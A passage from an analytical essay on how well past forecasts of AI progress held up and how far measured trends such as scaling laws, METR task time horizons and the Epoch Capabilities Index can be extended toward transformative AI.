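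Muehlhauser had commissioned this work for Open Philanthropy, but he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score. One from 1964 says that by 2000 automation will have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it's unclear whether a chess computer would count. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, so it's hard to tell whether being right half the time is a fine result, as it would be for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence, or a terrible one, as it would be at 90 percent. There is rarely a baseline for how hard the questions were. Most forecasters also had no reason to think anyone would check their forecasts, so it's unclear how hard they tried.

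### Twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking people for numerical probabilities and then waiting decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters in both years estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and those in 1997 also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

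For each forecast, the researchers calculated a Brier score,

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts reached further ahead. In a follow-up article, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors call the nuclear specialists' success a surprise, because earlier research had found that specialists in world politics hardly beat well-informed generalists.

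So people can sometimes see 25 years ahead. But the evidence comes from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers gave them a fair chance by choosing questions about things that change slowly and have known warning signs, such as a weapons program. Only 12 percent of the 25-year nuclear questions ended in a change, and 65 percent of all the probabilities people gave were zero. A forecaster could do quite well by mostly predicting no change. TAI, by contrast, would by definition change things quickly, and it has few precedents from which anyone could learn the warning signs.

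### Too early

AI researchers have a reputation for promising too much, and some of them deserve it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ large numbers of them. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do. Hinton was also too optimistic about the software, but he made a second mistake: he inferred what would happen to a profession from what software could do with an image, when radiologists do a good deal besides reading images.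 Lazar would call this technological determinism.

### Too late

Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction. That year the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. The participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither changed the other's views very much.

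When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

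Forecasts about research mathematics were much less accurate. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking very similar questions each time. In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054, almost thirty years away, for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

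Other forecasters did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel called LEAP, whose 339 experts gave a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. His forecast scores 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by giving a 50 percent chance. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), he explains that he had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas.

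There were about four months of warning before the Navier-Stokes result, which is enough time to update a survey but not to pass a law. The warning came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026).

Todd then compared other forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Some are his own, but he notes that he was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests at the top of the table.

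| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
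| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

An AI's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI can complete at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest recorded horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model, Mythos, to its results. Todd estimates that AI had already reached three hours in April, so the panelists' forecasts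 for eight months ahead roughly described what AI could already do.

### Who came closest

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and eighteen.

Another of the more accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that many readers thought wildly fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, so something it put two years away would take between 2.2 and 2.9 years. All three work for the AI Futures Project, so their estimate isn't independent, but Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate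 forecasts. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

The scenario that held up so well described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events. Its dates were earlier than their median dates, which they thought were as likely to be too early as too late.

The misses in the table don't show that company leaders and the writers of fast scenarios are better forecasters, because the five misses are not independent. If AI started improving faster in 2024, as Todd thinks it did, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue would all exceed expectations together, and whoever was most optimistic in general would look best on all of them. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to be optimistic whatever the evidence. Eighteen months of unusually fast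 progress would make their forecasts look good even if they had no special insight, just as a few years of slow progress would have made the sceptics' forecasts look good.

Todd's explanations of his errors are more informative than the ranking. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, because he had not fully taken in that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. If a model's score rises from 2 percent to 4 in one period, adding two points per period gives a forecast of 10 percent after three more periods, while doubling each period gives 32. The doubling has to stop somewhere below 100 percent, but early on the difference is large, and forecasters who extend a straight line will think they are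 being careful.

Something similar may explain why superforecasters did so badly. Forecasters are often advised to start from how often a kind of event has happened before and adjust from there. That works well for borders and elections, but poorly when the rate of change is itself rising, because every past figure is then too low. If this is the explanation, superforecasters should be able to correct for it, and there are signs that they have. In the 2026 survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

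### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Their forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were also fairly close. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four sources would keep driving AI progress through 2028: training with more data and computing power, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software around models so that they can act as agents. So far, all four have continued to do so.

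Forecasters have done better on the effects of AI than on the technology, which looks like the reverse of what Wise found. But the forecast about GDP was a forecast of no change, and national statistics seldom move much in eighteen months. Like a prediction in 1997 that most borders would stay put, such a forecast is usually right but is little help in predicting when an exception will come. The economic part of TAI would be such an exception. The record does count against inferring an economic effect directly from an impressive capability, as Hinton did, because by late 2026 AI could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations while most people's jobs were still much the same.

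### What the question does to the answer

Forecasts of TAI itself are harder to interpret than forecasts of a test score, because small differences in the question lead to very different dates. In its June 2026 results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported when LEAP's members expect AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this will happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

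It is easy to drop the assumption when repeating the date. The chance that the milestone arrives by 2050 is

P(by 2050) = P(by 2050 | this century) × P(this century).

If a panelist thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the milestone arrives this century, and her median date is 2050 assuming it does, then she gives it a 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, chance of arriving by 2050. A newspaper that reported "experts expect it by 2050" would be presenting as expected something she considers less likely than not. This is a small example of the error Nordmann complained about, in which a conditional claim loses its condition.

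Surveys of AI researchers show how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the 2,778 participants put even odds on "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and on "full automation of labor" by 2116. The first is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates are 69 years apart, though one would expect them to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

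The two dates are 69 years apart, although they are forecasts of nearly the same thing. Perhaps the word "occupation" made some respondents think of actual nurses and electricians, and of how slowly employers would replace them, even though the question was only about what would be feasible. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first date also moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

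Forecasts depend on the form of the question, even when the milestone is the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers then checked and revised it.

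Tetlock's research suggests a possible explanation for the inconsistencies in the AI surveys, though applying it to them is only a guess. If an event has probability *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. A 1 percent annual risk therefore becomes 63 percent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates, and that some give almost the same probability for ten years as for twenty-five. This habit would show up more in answers to questions that supply the years than in answers to questions that ask for a year.

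LEAP also had a wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out. The figure stayed the same, but it isn't the probability of the scenario. An expert could be certain that the rapid scenario won't happen and still expect 23 percent of the panel to choose it.

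All this makes it hard to tell whether opinion about TAI has caught up with events. LEAP's members gave their dates in spring 2026, after two and a half years of fast progress, and their milestone leaves out most physical work. Yet their dates are no earlier than 2047, the date researchers gave in 2023 for a milestone covering every task. The panelists may be more cautious people, or they may have seen the 90th percentile as a high bar. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the same people both questions.

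### Bias and scatter

The error in a set of forecasts has two parts, which a standard formula in statistics separates:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the forecasts are off on average, and variance is how widely they scatter around that average. If everyone says 2040 and the event comes in 2030, the whole error is bias, and next time you can subtract ten years. If half the forecasters say 2028 and half say 2060, shifting every forecast by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, and you can't tell from the forecasts alone which half to believe.

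Since about 2022, short-term forecasts of what AI can do have clearly tended to underestimate progress. It is reasonable to correct for this by expecting next year's models to beat the median forecast on most tests. The correction should be modest, though, because the bias has not been steady over longer periods. Simon's predictions were far too early, and the forecasts in Mullins's collection were too early about as often as too late. If AI progress slows, people who have learned to adjust their forecasts upward will overshoot, and they may take a year or two to notice.

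Applying the correction to TAI is much less reasonable. In December 2024, researchers expected a major mathematical result in about 29 years. It took 21 months, so their estimate was too long by a factor of about 17. If LEAP's experts are wrong by the same factor, the milestone they expect in 2050 will arrive in the autumn of 2027. A few serious forecasters do expect something like that, but this calculation is not a good reason to believe it, because it applies an error about one mathematical question to all office work. The revenue forecast, which was too low, would give a much smaller factor. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its predictions of human-level AI against. Nobody can measure the bias of TAI forecasts until TAI arrives, which is too late for the measurement to be useful.

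Most of what remains is scatter among forecasters, and it doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the facts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. For example, Lifland and two colleagues share a mathematical model and publish their estimates together. In August 2026 each gave a date by which he was 90 percent sure that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, if development went as fast as was technically feasible. One said April 2030, another January 2050 and the third October 2070. Discussion may not narrow such gaps, since four months of it in the 2022 tournament made little difference.

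The record therefore gives a ministry preparing for TAI fairly firm grounds to plan for AI systems somewhat more capable than the typical forecaster expects over the next year or two. It doesn't give the ministry a date for TAI, even to the nearest decade. If a measure takes five years to prepare, the ministry has to decide whether to start without knowing whether TAI is two years away or twenty-five.

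## How far can measured trends in AI be extended?

In Mullins's collection of old forecasts, extending a measured trend worked better than collecting expert opinion. AI researchers now have several trends to extend, including how well models predict text, how they score on large collections of tests, and how long the tasks they can finish are. Most forecasts of TAI rely on at least one of these trends.

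### Computing power and error

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Researchers score the predictions with a number called loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If *p* is always 1/10, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely words.

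In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a version with two inputs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. The fitted values of α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. Halving the second term therefore takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computing power.

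These costs are high, but developers know them in advance because they can fit the curve to small, cheap models and predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. For this reason, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Nobody can tell from a model's predicted loss which skills it will have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) makes this point using OpenAI's GPT-3. Loss improved smoothly as the model grew, but accuracy at adding three-digit numbers jumped. It was below 1 percent for versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for the version with 13 billion, and 80 percent for the version with 175 billion.

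All-or-nothing scoring partly explains why scores sometimes jump suddenly. Suppose a problem has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time solves about 3 percent of the problems, since 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 98 percent it solves 82 percent. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps came from this kind of scoring.

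Developers have since learned to predict some scores by using an intermediate step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3. From small models, they predicted how much probability the full-sized model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then used results from earlier models to convert that probability into a score. Their prediction was only slightly too low. But the method needs an existing test, so it can't produce a list of the skills a larger model will have.

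Loss also describes only pretraining, the first stage of training. As Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming came from that later stage, so a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed it.

### When the curve bends

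Scaling laws relate a model's loss to inputs such as computing power, but not to time. To get a date, a forecaster also has to predict how fast companies will add computing power and find better methods, and either rate can change abruptly.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend in January would have greatly underestimated how far loss would fall by the autumn.

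The change may have a fairly ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, using its existing computing power. This is a guess from public information, which gw offers as the default explanation unless another proves better. If it is right, the fast rate should last only until OpenAI has applied the accumulated research.

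Test scores complicate the picture because their trend did not bend when the loss trend did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more before they answer. Loss does not measure that difference. Whether AI progress appears to have sped up in 2026 therefore depends partly on whether one looks at loss or test scores.

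Over longer periods, the supply of computing power limits how far any of these trends can continue. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI judged that the computing power used for the largest training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year, could keep growing at that rate to 2030. A single run could by then use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training did. The tightest limits they found were electricity and chip manufacturing capacity. A shortage of text and the time signals take to travel between chips would matter later.

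Growth could slow well before it stopped. If computing power doubled every year instead of quadrupling, a trend that depended entirely on it would progress half as fast, so a quantity that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. Better methods could make up some of the difference, but no law comparable to Hoffmann's describes how quickly researchers will find them.

### Timing tasks

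A fall in loss of 0.156 means little to anyone outside a laboratory. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed expressing what an AI can do in human working time, and METR has published task time horizons ever since. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, goes as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has to use estimates instead.
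2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of any length.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

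P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. (It has nothing to do with the β in the scaling law.) Take an agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and a β of 1. It has a 33 percent chance at a 16-hour task and an 80 percent chance at a two-hour one, so its 80 percent horizon is two hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Among tasks as long as an agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

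In early 2026, time horizons rose so quickly that METR had trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR added in May had a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

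The intervals are wide because the suite had few long tasks and the models solve most of them. It had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. In a March note, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. An agent that could do every task in the suite might have a horizon of 40 hours or of 4,000 hours.

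METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

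That is progress, but it is hard to graph. METR can test an agent on hundreds of examples and fit a curve when a program either runs or doesn't, so the trend that forecasters know best covers the work that is easiest to check. When a few experts have to judge whether an idea is any good, METR gets a handful of opinions on a rough scale. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

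### Doubling times

Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by their doubling time. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had earlier estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. METR's more recent figure comes from a larger set of tasks and includes later models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) looked at much the same evidence in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, where Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of four months and Lifland on four and a half.

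These differences matter a great deal after two years. Starting from three hours at 80 percent success in April 2026, a doubling every four months gives six doublings in 24 months:

3 × 2⁶ = 192 hours.

With a doubling every seven months, the result is

3 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 32 hours.

By April 2028, an AI would reliably finish tasks that take a person nearly five working weeks if the faster trend continues, or four days if the slower one does. Even on the slower trend, an AI would reliably finish eight-hour tasks in early 2027, about three years before the experts on the LEAP panel expected it.

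In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimates every human time by half, every horizon is too long by half, but the doubling time is unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data.

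Not every doubling of an AI's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a tenfold increase. Progress would have seemed to speed up as models crossed the easier range, even if they were improving steadily. This can't easily explain the fast growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty again rises almost evenly with the logarithm of time.

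Forecasters also have to decide how long the horizon must be for the milestone they are predicting. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the trend to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon this requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the predicted date about six months earlier.

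A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.4 doublings from three hours. If each doubling takes four months, the time horizon reaches a working year in 38 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon gets there in 25 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, in 58. The date therefore ranges from spring 2028 to early 2031. In the faster case, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in summer 2029. Forecasters would need much cleaner data than METR's to rule out any of these three cases.

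METR compared several shapes of curve in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It didn't try to fit an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

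Task length may stop being a meaningful measure at the far end of these projections. Cotra observes that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but any manager would divide a year-long software project. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can do 80 hours of work might be able to handle a project of any size, with some copies managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly could take two months. A task length of 192 hours could therefore be near the end of the trend line or just another point on it, depending on how well long projects can be divided.

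### Combining many tests

Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to deal with the fact that tests wear out. Models from 2023 score close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026, and current models score close to 100 percent on the old ones, so no single test can track progress for long. The index assigns each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*, chosen so that

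expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

fits all the known scores as well as possible. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

The highest score on the index began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that this speedup came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a similar estimate from METR, which puts Anthropic's recent pace at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

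Nostalgebraist thinks each company may have had one speed-up from the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, but at different times. If so, the industry has not sped up twice, and a forecaster should extend the current trend without adding further speed-ups. A forecaster who thinks Anthropic's speed-up came from AI helping with the research would have reason to expect more speed-ups.

Unlike hours, points on the index have no natural meaning. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight line into a curve, so "twice as fast" is less reliable than it sounds when it compares distant years. A sudden bend is more robust, because any smooth stretching of the scale changes the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

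METR's horizons also grew faster from 2024, but this is only partly independent confirmation. Reinforcement learning helps most with work that a computer can check, and both measures rely heavily on such work. Forecasters of manufacturing costs face a similar problem. They can predict costs from the passage of time, as in Moore's law, or from the total amount produced, as in Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of these methods is wrong, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

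### How wrong extended trends tend to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors in forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they used only the previous five annual changes to forecast a technology's cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared these forecasts, more than 6,000 in total, with the actual costs.

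Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks don't cancel out the following year, so they accumulate. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of past changes used and τ the number of steps ahead, the expected squared error is roughly

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict however much data they have. The τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift. Each accounts for half the squared error when τ = *m*, meaning the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, the misjudged drift matters more. With few observations, *K* is also uncertain, and the whole expression has to be multiplied by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).

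METR's series is short enough for all of this to matter. Suppose a forecaster divides the two years to April 2026 into six steps of four months, finds an average growth of one doubling per step, and looks six steps ahead. Then *m* and τ are both 6, and the expected squared error is

(5/3) × *K*² × (6 + 6) = 20*K*².

If a typical shock is half a doubling, the typical error is √20 × 0.5, or about 2.2 doublings, a factor of 4.7. The forecast of 192 hours becomes a range from about 41 hours to about 900, and the actual value would still fall outside that range fairly often.

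*K* may be larger than half a doubling. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and the line they fitted would put *K* above one doubling per step here, though this would extend the line far beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data. They also found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which roughly doubled the squared errors. Correcting for this persistence while keeping *K* at half a doubling gives a range of about 21 to 1,700 hours, which now includes the 32 hours that the slower doubling time gave.

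More data would help if the drift stayed the same. In the tests, forecasts improved as *m*, the number of years of past data used, increased, up to the 16 years available. But an AI forecast that uses data from 2019 onward mixes the old, slower trend with the new one, while starting in 2024 leaves very little data.

The formula treats the drift as fixed, so it does not account for a change in the trend itself. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven the day after the forecast, the horizon predicted for two years later will be too high by 2.6 doublings, or a factor of six, before any random shocks. The error in doublings grows in proportion to τ, and no amount of past data reduces it.

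Several trends in Farmer and Lafond's data broke, but they judged that breaks were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. It isn't clear that their judgment carries over to AI. They studied costs, mostly of chemicals and hardware, and had dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement. METR's horizons, the ECI and OpenAI's loss have all changed slope at least once since the start of 2024. So far the changes have been toward faster progress, but a shortage of electricity or chips could cause a slowdown.

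### From hours to a changed society

Even if the forecast is right and AI has a horizon of 192 hours in April 2028, it would not be able to take over every job that consists of five-week projects. METR explains why using the example of an eight-hour horizon. It measures tasks by how long they would take a newcomer, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would be much faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and produce results that no computer can score.

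Companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in real work. Naam (2026) compares them with horizons extrapolated from the ECI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR never measured the extrapolated horizons, and some of the gap may come from extending the trend too far. But the gap is consistent with METR's findings on messy tasks, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite.

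The gap's implications for TAI depend on whether it is stable. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, real work would follow the benchmark about 20 months later. Forecasters could add that delay to their dates. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, though four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this. If the gap is growing, real work has its own, slower doubling time, and dates based on the benchmark will be too early by a margin that increases every year.

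Extending METR's trend can at best give a rough date for the capability *C* in a conditional projection, and only if *C* is something like writing software. Whether the economy is transformed or a particular harm *H* occurs also depends on what employers, customers and courts do once the capability exists, which METR doesn't measure.

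## Will transformative AI be built like today's systems?

A trend can continue after the technology behind it has changed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology improves exponentially and then levels off, while a newer one takes over and sustains overall exponential progress. If AI develops this way, a forecaster could correctly extend the trend in task horizons and still be wrong about what kind of machine will reach a given horizon.

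Lazar needs to know what kind of system TAI will be, as well as when it will arrive, because his method is to study and adjust existing systems. His essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that if TAI comes within a decade, it will probably resemble current systems at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1 resembles GPT-2.

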